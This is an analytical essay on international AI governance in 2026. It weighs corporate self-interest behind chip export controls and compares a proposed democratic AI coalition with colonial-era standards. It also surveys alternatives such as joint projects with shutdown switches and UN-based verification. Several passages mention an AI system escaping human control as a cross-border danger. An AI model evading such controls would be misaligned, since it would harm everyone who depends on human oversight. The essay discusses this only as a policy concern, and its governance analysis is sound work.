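Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai make the most detailed case against Anthropic's motives in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), published three days after the June cut-off. They argue that Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* served commercial and political purposes as well as public ones, though they accept that safety and profit can reinforce each other.

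Yao and Guo begin their commercial argument with investors, who they think could price Anthropic's reputation for safety as an asset before a share sale because of Amodei's essay. In it, Amodei described catastrophic risks and then pointed to Anthropic's support for safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. He also cited its pledge to cover increases in electricity prices, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

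They make a similar point about testing. Amodei's proposed tests would apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Anthropic already pays for adversarial testing and compliance reviews, so the rule would add little to its costs. Start-ups, universities and open-source developers would have to find the money and chips, and some might give up competing.

Yao and Guo also see commercial motives in Anthropic's reaction to the June order. After warning the public about dangerous models, the company stressed that the flaw in its own model was narrow and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capability.

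Yao and Guo's political argument is that Anthropic wanted to repair its relations with the Trump administration. Amodei proposed to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, although the danger does not stop at borders. They take this as a sign that he was fitting safety to an "America First" agenda, and they interpret the democratic coalition and the tighter chip controls the same way. If Anthropic was trying to repair relations, the attempt backfired, because the June cut-off came the day after the essay appeared. Yao and Guo conclude that a company with customers everywhere takes a serious risk when it ties itself to one state's strategy.

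The argument about testing is partly right. A threshold near today's frontier would spare universities, since hardly any could assemble tens of thousands of advanced chips. It would mostly affect large competitors such as Meta and xAI. But as chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover smaller developers too, unless lawmakers kept raising it. China's registration and security assessment rules also create a barrier.

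The political explanation is weaker. The administration approved H200 sales to China around January 2026, the month Amodei argued against selling China any chips. In February he refused to drop limits on military use that the Pentagon opposed. He may still have hoped in June to mend relations, but he kept asking for stricter chip controls than the administration wanted.

Fudan is a Chinese state university, and China would gain if the controls ended. Yao and Guo could still be right, as Amodei could be despite Anthropic's profits.

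### Nvidia's opposite interest

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wants America to lead in AI, but he opposes a complete ban on chip sales to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he thinks sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while a ban would help Huawei and push them to develop their own.

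Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, so his view is also good for Nvidia. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia earned about $2.4 billion, or 2.1% of its revenue, from licensed chips in China, according to *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The American government also has an interest, because its arrangement for H200 sales includes a 25% tariff, which could be worth about $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales.

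In November, during the 11 days between Huang's resignation over a personal scandal and his return, Nvidia announced without explanation that it had stopped these shipments. Once back, Huang again argued for selling to China, and senators from both parties attacked his motives. At the hearing on 3 December, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused him of spending years raising profits at the expense of national security, and the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said profit would never come before patriotism (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

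Readers can judge Huang's argument without knowing his motives. If export controls were helping Huawei catch up, its output should be rising as a share of Nvidia's, but the projection that Anthropic cites shows that share falling. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips, so more American sales might not keep China dependent for long. Neither point shows what would happen over ten years, the period that matters most to Huang's argument.

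Nvidia and Anthropic are opponents in some ways, but they also share a financial interest. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, including part of an investment from Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). Nvidia therefore profits if Anthropic beats its Chinese competitors, though it also wants to sell chips to those competitors.

In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks the scandal over Huang distracts from the question of whether export controls are wise. He blames the controls partly on lobbying by a few big American companies that want protection from foreign competitors. He argues that the United States came to lead digital markets by keeping them open, and that its attempt to control encryption in the 1990s failed. Lobbying by Anthropic could help explain why the chip controls have become stricter, but it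 cannot explain how they began, because Washington imposed them in October 2022 and Anthropic had no revenue until 2023.

### From being ahead to deserving to lead

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic argues that responsibility for how the most advanced AI develops "should rest with democratically elected governments". Yet in the future it hopes for, every leading laboratory is in the United States. This argument does not support a preference for American laboratories, because a laboratory in Seoul or Paris would also answer to an elected government.

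Scott was more direct at the Senate hearing, where he spoke of preserving American "dominance for generations to come". Huang and Anthropic disagree about China, but both describe a future in which the United States stays ahead of its allies too. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts accuse American officials of stretching the meaning of national security to restrict chip sales. China's record in Xinjiang gives other governments better reasons for concern than the experts acknowledge. The experts' accusation is more convincing when American rules favour American companies over those of another democracy, as the November 2026 chip rule does in Brazil.

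The American lead does give the coalition a practical reason to start with the United States, since no other country could supply the best models or most of the chip designs. O'Keefe makes roughly this argument for putting America and its allies at the core of his plan. The argument would stop applying if another country caught up, unlike a claim that America deserves to lead. Critics suspect that practical arguments are turning into that claim.

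### How much to discount an interested argument

A company that profits from a policy would probably support it whether or not it was wise, so its support is weak evidence that the policy is wise. Suppose a reader thinks tighter chip controls have a 50% chance of being wise. If Anthropic would support them 95% of the time when they are wise and 80% of the time when they are not, its support should raise the reader's estimate only to 54%. If a company that would lose money from the controls would support them 30% of the time when they are wise and 5% of the time when they are not, its support should raise the estimate to 86%.

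The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's opposition, which should lower the estimate only slightly. Self-interest is not evidence that either company is wrong. A reader who rejected everything interested parties said would have to ignore both companies, as well as Fudan and the US government, leaving hardly anyone who knows the subject well.

It makes more sense to check which claims have support from people with less to gain. Reuters found extensive evidence that Chinese organisations use American models' output, so Anthropic is not the only source for its complaint about distillation. British government testers helped show that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. But Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead depends much more on its own reasoning, so readers should discount it more.

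A proposer's self-interest also justifies rules that bind the proposer. Under Amodei's June plan, the government could block Anthropic's models, which would be a real constraint if Congress passed the plan. The company's voluntary arrangements are much weaker. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

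### A costly ban and Gulf money

Another way to judge sincerity is to see whether people keep to a principle when it goes against their own interests. Anthropic faced two such tests in 2025.

In September Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or other unsupported regions. It already barred customers inside China, but some had kept access through foreign subsidiaries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or help intelligence services. The paper also gives a competitive reason, which is that these customers might distil Anthropic's models and compete with American and allied companies.

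Anthropic gave no revenue figure in that announcement. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would affect revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The following February, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, put the effect at "several hundred million dollars". Both figures come from the company, and Amodei had a reason to favour the larger description because he was defending Anthropic's patriotism in its dispute with the Pentagon.

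Anthropic had reported in its September 2025 funding announcement that sales were running at over $5 billion a year. If the ban cost between $200 million and $500 million a year, Anthropic gave up about 4% to 10% of that. This was a real sacrifice for a company that needed money for compute, though sales were running at $14 billion a year by the following February. The ban is evidence that Anthropic takes its position on China seriously. It is weaker evidence of selflessness, because the ban also made Anthropic's models harder for competitors to copy.

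The other test came in July 2025, when someone leaked a message from Amodei to his staff about seeking investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes him as writing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Amodei acknowledged that the deals would enrich "dictators". He called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult rule for a business to follow (The Decoder, *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*). According to The American Bazaar, he wanted purely financial investment, and Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money.

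According to Anthropic's announcements, the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, then took part in the $13 billion round of September 2025, the same month as the ban on Chinese-controlled customers. It invested again in the February 2026 round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company (Çelebi, 2026, *Anthropic secures $30B in Series G funding round*), helped to lead that round. Anthropic did not say how much either invested.

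Anthropic can reconcile the two decisions because its customer rule concerns control, and a minority investor does not control the company or necessarily get special access to its models. But Amodei argues for the coalition partly because he wants autocracies to have less power in a world with advanced AI, and a profitable stake in Anthropic makes two of them richer. American-led groupings have made a similar exception for the Gulf.

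Amodei's reason for taking the money was that refusing would let someone else get ahead, and a government might give the same reason for selling chips to an autocracy. By October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so the Gulf's money may have been less necessary than Amodei feared. But he could not have known that in July 2025, and the company's compute commitments were still about six times its cash. The episode suggests that Anthropic will give up some revenue for its principle but may compromise when it thinks its place at the frontier is at risk. A coalition under competitive pressure could do the same.

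### Would proponents accept another winner?

Suppose a Japanese company had the best models in 2028 and Japan wanted its own labs to receive scarce chips first. V-Dem currently rates Japan a liberal democracy and the United States only an electoral one. Anyone who cares mainly about democratic control should be willing to accept Japan's lead, and might even prefer it, but Huang's principle that America should always come first rules out accepting it.

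Amodei's position is less clear. In his June plan, he asks members to share chips freely and does not reserve the lead for the United States, so the plan is compatible with a Japanese lead. But a Japanese lead would not be the future Anthropic hopes for in the *2028* paper. The US government gave some indication of its position in June, when it refused even Britain an exemption from the cut-off.

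A democratic lead without any American company is an even harder test for Anthropic. Bengio's plan for non-profit laboratories in several democracies would satisfy the argument about elections and courts, and might reduce the commercial pressure to scale quickly. Anthropic could reasonably object that such laboratories would struggle to raise enough money, or that existing companies have more experience. But those objections are about competence and would need their own evidence.

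Critics should face the same question. Huang might want controls if Huawei made the best chips and American companies were trying to copy them. Beijing calls American chip controls an abuse of power, but it restricted its own rare earth exports when that gave it an advantage over Washington.

Proponents could respond to the charge of self-interest by agreeing now on how members would divide scarce chips if an American company lost the lead. Anthropic could also promise to support the same outside tests and limits on its own models if a French or Japanese company took the lead. It does not appear to have done so.

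## Does the proposal repeat colonial patterns?

In the nineteenth century, European governments also had a large technological lead and a moral argument for using it. They held that only "civilised" states had full legal rights, and they decided which states were civilised. A democracy test for AI can be compared to this, because it would again let a few powerful states sort the others by how they govern themselves.

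### The standard of civilisation

International lawyers called the European test the "standard of civilization", and the political scientist Gerrit Gong wrote its history in *The Standard of 'Civilization'* (1984). Prott's (1987) review of the book lists the five requirements Gong found. A civilised state protected life, property, trade and religion, especially for foreigners. It had a working bureaucracy and could defend itself. It obeyed international law and ran courts that gave justice to foreigners and citizens alike. It kept up permanent diplomatic relations, and it followed accepted customs, which ruled out slavery and polygamy. Gong pointed out that the test was circular, since its requirements described what liberal European states already valued and anyone who lived differently failed.

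Failing had practical consequences. In 1842 Britain threatened to bombard Nanjing and made China sign a treaty that fixed its tariffs at a low rate. Under the treaties of that period, Britons in China were subject to British rather than Chinese courts. Siam, now Thailand, never became a European colony, but it had to accept similar terms.

The legal scholar Antony Anghie, in *The Evolution of International Law* (2006), argues that for 500 years lawyers have repeatedly described a gap between civilised and uncivilised peoples, then written rules for closing it that justify intervention. He finds this pattern in the work of Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian who argued that native Americans were rational and therefore subject to the same natural law as Spaniards. Vitoria held that this law gave Spaniards a right to travel and trade in the Americas, so anyone who kept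 them out committed an act of war. In 1894 the Cambridge lawyer John Westlake wrote that "Government is the Test of Civilization", by which he meant a government under which European settlers could live much as they had at home.

Nobody clearly defined the standard of "civilization". Lai, in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, calls it "window dressing for power politics" and contrasts Japan, which made good use of the vague language, with China, which did not. Japan rewrote its legal codes, and in 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts there. Japan defeated China in war in 1895. Britain and the United States kept their courts in China until 1943. By then Japan had forced an unequal treaty on Korea and annexed it, so a country that met the standard could go on to treat others as it had been treated.

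### Mill's exception for "barbarians"

John Stuart Mill, one of the founders of modern liberalism, defended the double standard in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). He argued that civilised nations did not owe "barbarians" the respect they owed one another, because international rules depend on reciprocity and barbarians could not keep them. He also thought conquest would probably do them good, because independence held back their development. Mill was also defending his former employer, the East India Company, where he had worked for 35 years.

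Mill's first reason has a modern counterpart in the doubt, common among people who want a decisive lead over China, that Beijing would keep an agreement to hold back. But they are judging one government, and inspectors could test whether they are right, whereas Mill was judging the minds of whole peoples. Amodei does not propose in his essays to govern anyone for their own good, so Mill's second reason has no real counterpart there.

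Mill also admitted that British protection had made some Indian rulers worse. Because Britain promised to defend them against all enemies, foreign and domestic, they no longer had to fear rebellion, and many extorted so much that they ruined their own territories. Mill concluded that Britain should have annexed one of these states, Oudh, much sooner, but one might instead conclude that Britain should not have propped up Oudh's rulers in the first place. A coalition that supplied AI defences to a friendly monarch would also risk making him a worse ruler, since he would need his subjects' support less.

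Mill mostly opposed imposing free institutions on nations he considered civilised, because he thought people would not keep a freedom that others had won for them. But he wanted free countries to stop despots from helping each other crush rebels, and predicted that whichever country did so would lead "an alliance of free peoples" too strong for any group of despots. The political scientist Michael Doyle observes in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* that liberals have used the same principles to defend non-intervention and to override it.

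In the same essay, Mill argued against withholding technology. The British government had opposed the Suez Canal. Mill thought that even if the canal would help enemy navies reach India, this could not justify keeping "all the rest of mankind out of some great advantage", and that a nation which acted on the principle that it could would entitle the rest of the world to unite against it. Amodei could answer that powerful AI is much more dangerous than a shorter sea route. That is a good reason to withhold systems that can design weapons or break into computer networks. It is a weaker reason to withhold a system that only reads X-rays, though the same chips can run both.

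### The League's mandates

After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands and held them as "mandates" under the League of Nations rather than annexing them. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* describes the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and entrusts their "tutelage" to "advanced nations". It calls their well-being "a sacred trust of civilization".

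Article 22 set out three grades of mandate. Some former Ottoman communities could expect independence after a period of advice, and their wishes were supposed to count heavily in choosing a supervisor. In Central Africa, the supervising power would govern directly but had to ban abuses such as the slave trade. In South West Africa and some Pacific islands, the supervising power could govern the land as part of its own territory. Each supervising power wrote its own annual report, which a commission examined before advising the League's Council. The article set no date for supervision to end and no test a people could pass to end it.

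Leonard Woolf, a British critic of empire, wrote in *Mandates and Empire* (1920) that Article 22 would revolutionise Europe's relations with Asians and Africans if governments put it into practice. But Anghie quotes a British official, Sir Arthur Hirtzel, who wanted Iraq to have "Arab institutions which we can safely leave while pulling the strings ourselves".

In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, Anghie explains that his interest in the subject began with Nauru, a Pacific island rich in phosphate. Australia, Britain and New Zealand held the mandate to govern Nauru and had promised to act as trustees for its people. But they profited from the Nauruans' phosphate, mining much of the island to fertilise their own farms and paying the Nauruans very little. Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and Australia settled four years later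 for 107 million Australian dollars.

The League of Nations largely stopped ranking peoples by race and instead used the economic terms "advanced" and "backward", but Anghie shows that much the same countries still ranked highest. A coalition therefore cannot answer the charge that it repeats colonial patterns just by showing that its test never mentions race.

### May liberal states rank the others?

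Hardly anyone defends the standard of civilisation now, but philosophers still disagree about whether liberal states may give other states a lower status because of how they are governed. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the liberal philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal states should treat some non-liberal societies as equals. He called a society "decent" if it had no aggressive aims, respected basic human rights, and had a legal system that its officials sincerely believed served the common good. It also had to consult its people, but didn't have to give them equal votes. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets members of other religions worship freely and consults them.

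Rawls thought that denying respect to nonliberal peoples he called "decent" would make them bitter, and that they were more likely to reform if others let them do it in their own way. He even opposed government subsidies meant to encourage other peoples to become more liberal. Amodei's 2024 proposal to offer countries benefits for helping to spread democracy comes close to such a subsidy.

Rawls did not extend tolerance to aggressive states or those that seriously violated human rights. His argument therefore offers little support for tolerating China's government, given its record in Xinjiang. It offers more for tolerating a peaceful monarchy that consulted its people and let them live as they wished. Critics such as the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan think even this goes too far, because a liberal state that respects such a country's rulers may be abandoning the country's dissidents. Amodei's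 June 2026 version of the proposal falls between the two views. It would admit a country without competitive elections, but only if that country accepted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that go well beyond Rawls's list of basic rights.

International lawyers have had a similar argument. In *Two liberalisms* (2001), Gerry Simpson contrasted "Charter liberalism", which respects states' sovereignty as the UN Charter does, with "liberal anti-pluralism", which allows some states' sovereignty to be overridden for liberal ends. In *The End of the End of History* (2016), he thought he had made the contrast too neat. The Charter lets the Security Council override sovereignty, and liberal anti-pluralists support intervention in some places and resist it in others.

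Simpson also doubted that dividing states into liberal and illiberal explains much about their behavior. Great powers of both kinds are reluctant to submit to international courts, while Iran, Serbia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have brought cases to the International Court of Justice. This evidence is limited, because a government can bring a case without being law-abiding, but it fits Leeds's finding that great powers broke more of their alliance promises than other states. If power matters as much as regime type, a coalition led by the United States has no special claim to be the one that follows the rules.

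Simpson's criticism of the Concert of Democracies also applies to AI. The Princeton plan expected Mexico to be a member, and Simpson objected that it counted Mexico's elections but ignored the violence of the country's drug war. A government can pass a test based on elections while treating many of its own people brutally.

### Colonial critiques of AI

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) applied this history to AI in *Decolonial AI*. Two of them worked at DeepMind, whose head, Demis Hassabis, called for an American-led coalition six years later. The paper uses "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and distinguishes "metropoles", the centres of power, from the "peripheries" that live with the centres' decisions.

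Some of their examples concern companies. The British firm Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection there was weaker than in Britain. AI developers also depend on very low-paid workers, many of them in former colonies, to label training data. These workers contribute to frontier AI but have no influence over who may use it.

Their examples from AI governance are more relevant to the coalition. A 2019 review of ethical guidelines for AI found few from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at that year's G20 summit in Osaka because they thought it ignored their interests. All three held competitive elections, but they still disagreed with other democracies about who should control data.

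A history of suffering under empire is no reason to trust a government with advanced AI. Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world too simply into the powerful and the oppressed. European powers and Japan imposed unequal treaties on China, for example, but China is now a centre of AI power, and its government uses AI against Uyghurs. Anghie similarly acknowledges that former colonies have mistreated minorities and smaller neighbours.

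In *Empire of AI* (2025), the American journalist Karen Hao likens the leading AI companies to empires that take other people's data, labour and land. She has also argued that such companies present themselves as good empires that must grow strong enough to beat an evil one. Some of the coalition's supporters talk in much the same way, but they could still be right about the Chinese Communist Party.

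### How close is the parallel?

The charge of colonialism has four parts: powerful states write the test, decide who passes, control something other states need, and describe exclusion as a stage in those states' education. The table compares the two historical systems with Amodei's June 2026 plan.

| | Standard of civilisation | League mandates | June 2026 coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | European powers | The war's victors | Apparently the founding democracies |
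| Who judges | The same powers | Mostly the supervising powers | Not stated |
| What they control | Navies, trade and legal recognition | The territory and its resources | Chips, chipmaking equipment and frontier models |
| Why others are excluded | They are not civilised | They cannot yet stand alone | They may use AI for repression or aggression |
| How exclusion ends | Reform or military strength | No date or test | Meeting the coalition's standards |

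The plan closely fits the first and third parts of the charge, and it would fit the second if the founders also judged compliance. It fits the fourth less well. Amodei says he would deny chips to outsiders for security and protection from tyranny, and he does not call any people too immature to govern itself. But he describes a group of advanced states that others may gradually join as they learn to meet its standards. Despite his promise of national authority, those standards would govern how a member watches and polices its own citizens. Many treaties limit what governments may do at home, but they are easier to defend when the governments they bind helped write them.

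The two tests also differ, most importantly in whom a country has to satisfy. Countries can change to pass either test, as Japan did with the old one, but Japan reformed its courts largely to satisfy foreign governments. South Koreans and Taiwanese ended their dictatorships in the 1980s and 1990s mainly for their own sake. South Korea and Taiwan, both Japanese colonies until 1945, now pass V-Dem's strict test, while Hungary, a European country, failed even the loose one at the end of 2025.

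The most important difference from colonial rule is that a country outside the coalition would keep its government, its territory and its freedom to download Chinese models. The people of Nauru could not refuse the mandate that placed them under foreign rule. This difference would shrink if the coalition gained a decisive lead, because other states would find it much harder to refuse its terms.

### Democracies that pass but do not write the rules

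The charge that the proposal repeats colonial patterns is strongest for Namibia. As South West Africa, it was one of the territories that Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant let a supervising power govern as its own. South Africa ruled it until 1990 and imposed apartheid there. Freedom House now rates Namibia Free, along with Ghana, Botswana and Jamaica, so all four would pass a test based on that rating. None of them makes advanced chips or frontier models, and the 2025 diffusion rule put all four in the same tier as Saudi Arabia.

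Countries like these could join Amodei's coalition once it existed, but the founders would already have written its standards, based largely on his proposals for the United States. His June essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of AI's benefits. Current Affairs complained that his January essay never mentions the United Nations, where these countries have a vote, and the June essay doesn't mention it either.

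Former colonies have been in this position before. According to Anghie, when they became independent, Western governments told them they had to accept the existing rules of international law as a condition of statehood. The new states then used their majority in the UN General Assembly to propose different economic rules, including ones that would give them more control over their own natural resources. Western governments replied that no state could be bound by rules it had not agreed to. They had not applied that principle to the new states, which had taken no part in writing the older rules.

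Supporters of a small founding group can reasonably reply that the states that make the chips would do most of the work of controlling them, and that negotiations among 80 or 90 governments might be too slow for the pace of AI development. But Namibia would also have to live with the results, including cyberattacks, lost jobs and whatever surveillance tools its neighbours bought. Negotiations among many countries can also be quick. In 1945, 50 countries finished the UN Charter in San Francisco in about two months, although they worked from a draft by the great powers, which refused to give up their veto. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), Simpson describes how an international order based on equal sovereignty has still given great powers a special status.

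### What would answer the charge

The coalition could invite every state that passed its test to help write the standards before they took effect. It could publish the test, apply it to the United States and the other founders, and let an independent panel judge the results. A country that met the standards would then join by a fixed date, so the founders could not keep it waiting for other reasons. People in member states would also need a way to complain directly to the panel, unlike inhabitants of the League of Nations mandates, who had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about.

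Voting rules would matter as much as who is invited. If the United States and the 18 partners from the diffusion rule's top tier founded the coalition, and the other 68 of V-Dem's 87 democracies joined later, a two-thirds majority would be 58 votes, so the newcomers could change the standards even if every founder objected. If changes needed unanimity, any one founder could keep the original rules in place forever. Weighting votes by chips or money would also favour the founders. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, the United States can block the most important decisions because they need 85% of the votes and it holds more than 15%.

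The founders would probably refuse the two-thirds rule, at least for export controls, because 58 countries without chip factories could then decide where the chips went. A compromise might require two majorities, one of all members and one of the main suppliers. Neither group could then impose rules on the other. Members might also receive a guaranteed share of computing power, so that small democracies would not have to ask for it each year.

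These changes would answer most of the objection about who writes and judges the test. They would do much less about who controls the resource, because the United States could still leave, or threaten to leave, and take its chip designs and models with it.

They also would not help people whose governments fail the test. A patient in Vietnam cannot vote her government out, but her hospital might lose access to the best diagnostic models because of that government. The coalition could reduce this harm by hosting medical and educational AI and offering it to everyone without political conditions. But it would still be deciding from abroad which uses of AI were safe for Vietnam.

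## What could replace form of government as the test?

A coalition could drop the democracy test and keep many of its other aims. Governments might instead judge one another by conduct, share control of a single project, set up an authority open to every state, or ban everyone from doing the most dangerous work.

Two imaginary countries show how much the choice of test matters. The first is a careful autocracy, where one party has ruled for decades. Its regulator tests every frontier model and has blocked two of them, and its laboratories guard their model weights closely, but the police use AI to find and follow the party's critics. The second is a careless democracy. It has free elections and independent courts, but its companies release powerful models without outside testing, and thieves have copied the weights of one. A democracy test lets the careless democracy build frontier AI and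 shuts out the careful autocracy.

### Judging states by their conduct

Under a conduct test, any state could take part if it met set standards on safety, security and repression. Amodei's June 2026 plan already contains most of what such a test would need. For safety, he wants outsiders to test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. For security, developers would have to protect their weights, hire people to try to break into their systems, and report serious incidents promptly. The limits on repression would resemble those he proposes for the United States.

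Form of government still matters in his plan because democracies would start the coalition. If conduct were the only test, the founders would have to pass it too, with the same judge as everyone else.

Some of these standards are much easier to check than others. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability wherever its developer is based, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3. Auditors need access to a laboratory to check its security. Repression is the hardest to check, because a government can hide how its police use AI and imprison the people who would expose it. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration avoided this problem by leaving repression out of it.

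Supporters of a democracy test can reply that institutions help predict conduct. A ruler who obeys the standards this year can abandon them next year, once he has the chips, if no court or voter can stop him. A conduct test therefore needs repeated inspections, and the coalition must be able to withdraw access. But democracies can change quickly too, as America's fall in V-Dem's ratings showed, so they would need the same inspections.

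A conduct test addresses the complaint that elections are a poor guide to safety. It addresses the colonial objection only if outsiders help write the standards. It does little to prevent a race, since Beijing would probably reject the limits on repression, lose access to chips and still have the same reasons to compete.

### Shared control on the Intelsat model

States that don't trust one another could build frontier AI together. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* in 2025. The report looks for lessons in Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful mental task as well as people can.

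The United States could have built the satellites alone. It chose partners largely because it wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War and foreign governments had to build or allow ground stations. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each country's votes depended on its use of international telephone lines, which gave the United States about 60%, and the US share could never fall below 50.5%.

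The Americans still needed allies with another 12.5% of the votes for 14 kinds of important decision. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

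Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, while its Soviet rival began in 1971 and stayed small. American control was temporary. Agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from an American company to Intelsat itself. US negotiators had expected this and accepted it to get a deal quickly. But Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to give up control later if its lead in AI is growing.

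Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a plan based on this history. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and Taiwan would not be a founder, to make the project easier for China to accept. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, although the draft treaty would permit some very large training runs with the project's approval and supervision.

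The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, and other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

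Companies would have no votes, which could weaken this check. If they bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or about 68%. It would then need only the consent of five other founders, and Forethought leaves that requirement out of its draft treaty.

The plan's physical safeguards may matter more than the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock a model. These measures would make it harder for Washington to break its promises once AI had made it stronger. But Forethought leaves open whether members could still enforce the rules against a country that had gained a decisive lead.

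A joint project would give allies more power over the leader than Amodei's coalition would, but form of government would still matter. Forethought prefers a group of democracies because each would fear domination by the others and demand limits on their power. It concedes that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It also wants the project to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much compute as anyone would otherwise use, so that the project has room to slow down at dangerous moments. The extra compute would first speed up AI, which is what worries Tegmark, and China might see the project as an American attempt to win.

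### Institutions open to every state

Two days after Amodei's June essay appeared, the former UN official Jordan Ryan (2026) responded in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. He welcomed the essay's call for binding regulation but rejected the international part of its argument. Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan thinks he forgets how governments dealt with those weapons. Besides forming alliances, governments created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were meant for rivals as well as allies.

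Ryan argues that a closed group can't manage dangers that cross its borders. A disease designed with AI, or an AI system that had escaped control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Inspectors need access to the places where the dangers are, which may be in countries the coalition distrusts. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

He is especially concerned about developing countries. Many have weak cyberdefences, economies that depend on a few digital platforms, and hospitals that could not handle a sudden rise in patients. They are among the countries most exposed to AI's dangers, yet they would have no part in designing the rules. He adds that a coalition that claims authority from democracy weakens that claim when it excludes the people its rules affect.

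Ryan proposes four steps:

1. The UN General Assembly starts talks on how to verify the safety of frontier AI, before the next big advance in what it can do.
2. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks take a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
3. Experts use the experience of arms control to design inspections that can work between rivals.
4. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition gains the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The UN would work on this with regional organisations and independent assessors.

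Ryan admits that verification is hard. Governments spent about a decade negotiating inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He sensibly concludes that governments should start designing inspections for AI early. But the collapse also shows that one powerful state, even a democracy, can stop a universal plan.

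The nuclear precedent is also unequal, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise never to acquire them. The treaty supports Ryan's case for including rivals, but not for giving every member the same rights. His plan also does little about repression. None of his four steps mentions it, and an organisation with many autocratic members would be unlikely to restrict government surveillance.

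The biggest obstacle now is that the great powers do not agree. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on nothing significant, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

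### The same limits for everyone

If no government can yet build superintelligence safely, it may not matter which one is most trustworthy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty that would stop everyone from trying to build it. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction.

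The proposed treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems, such as software for medical diagnosis.

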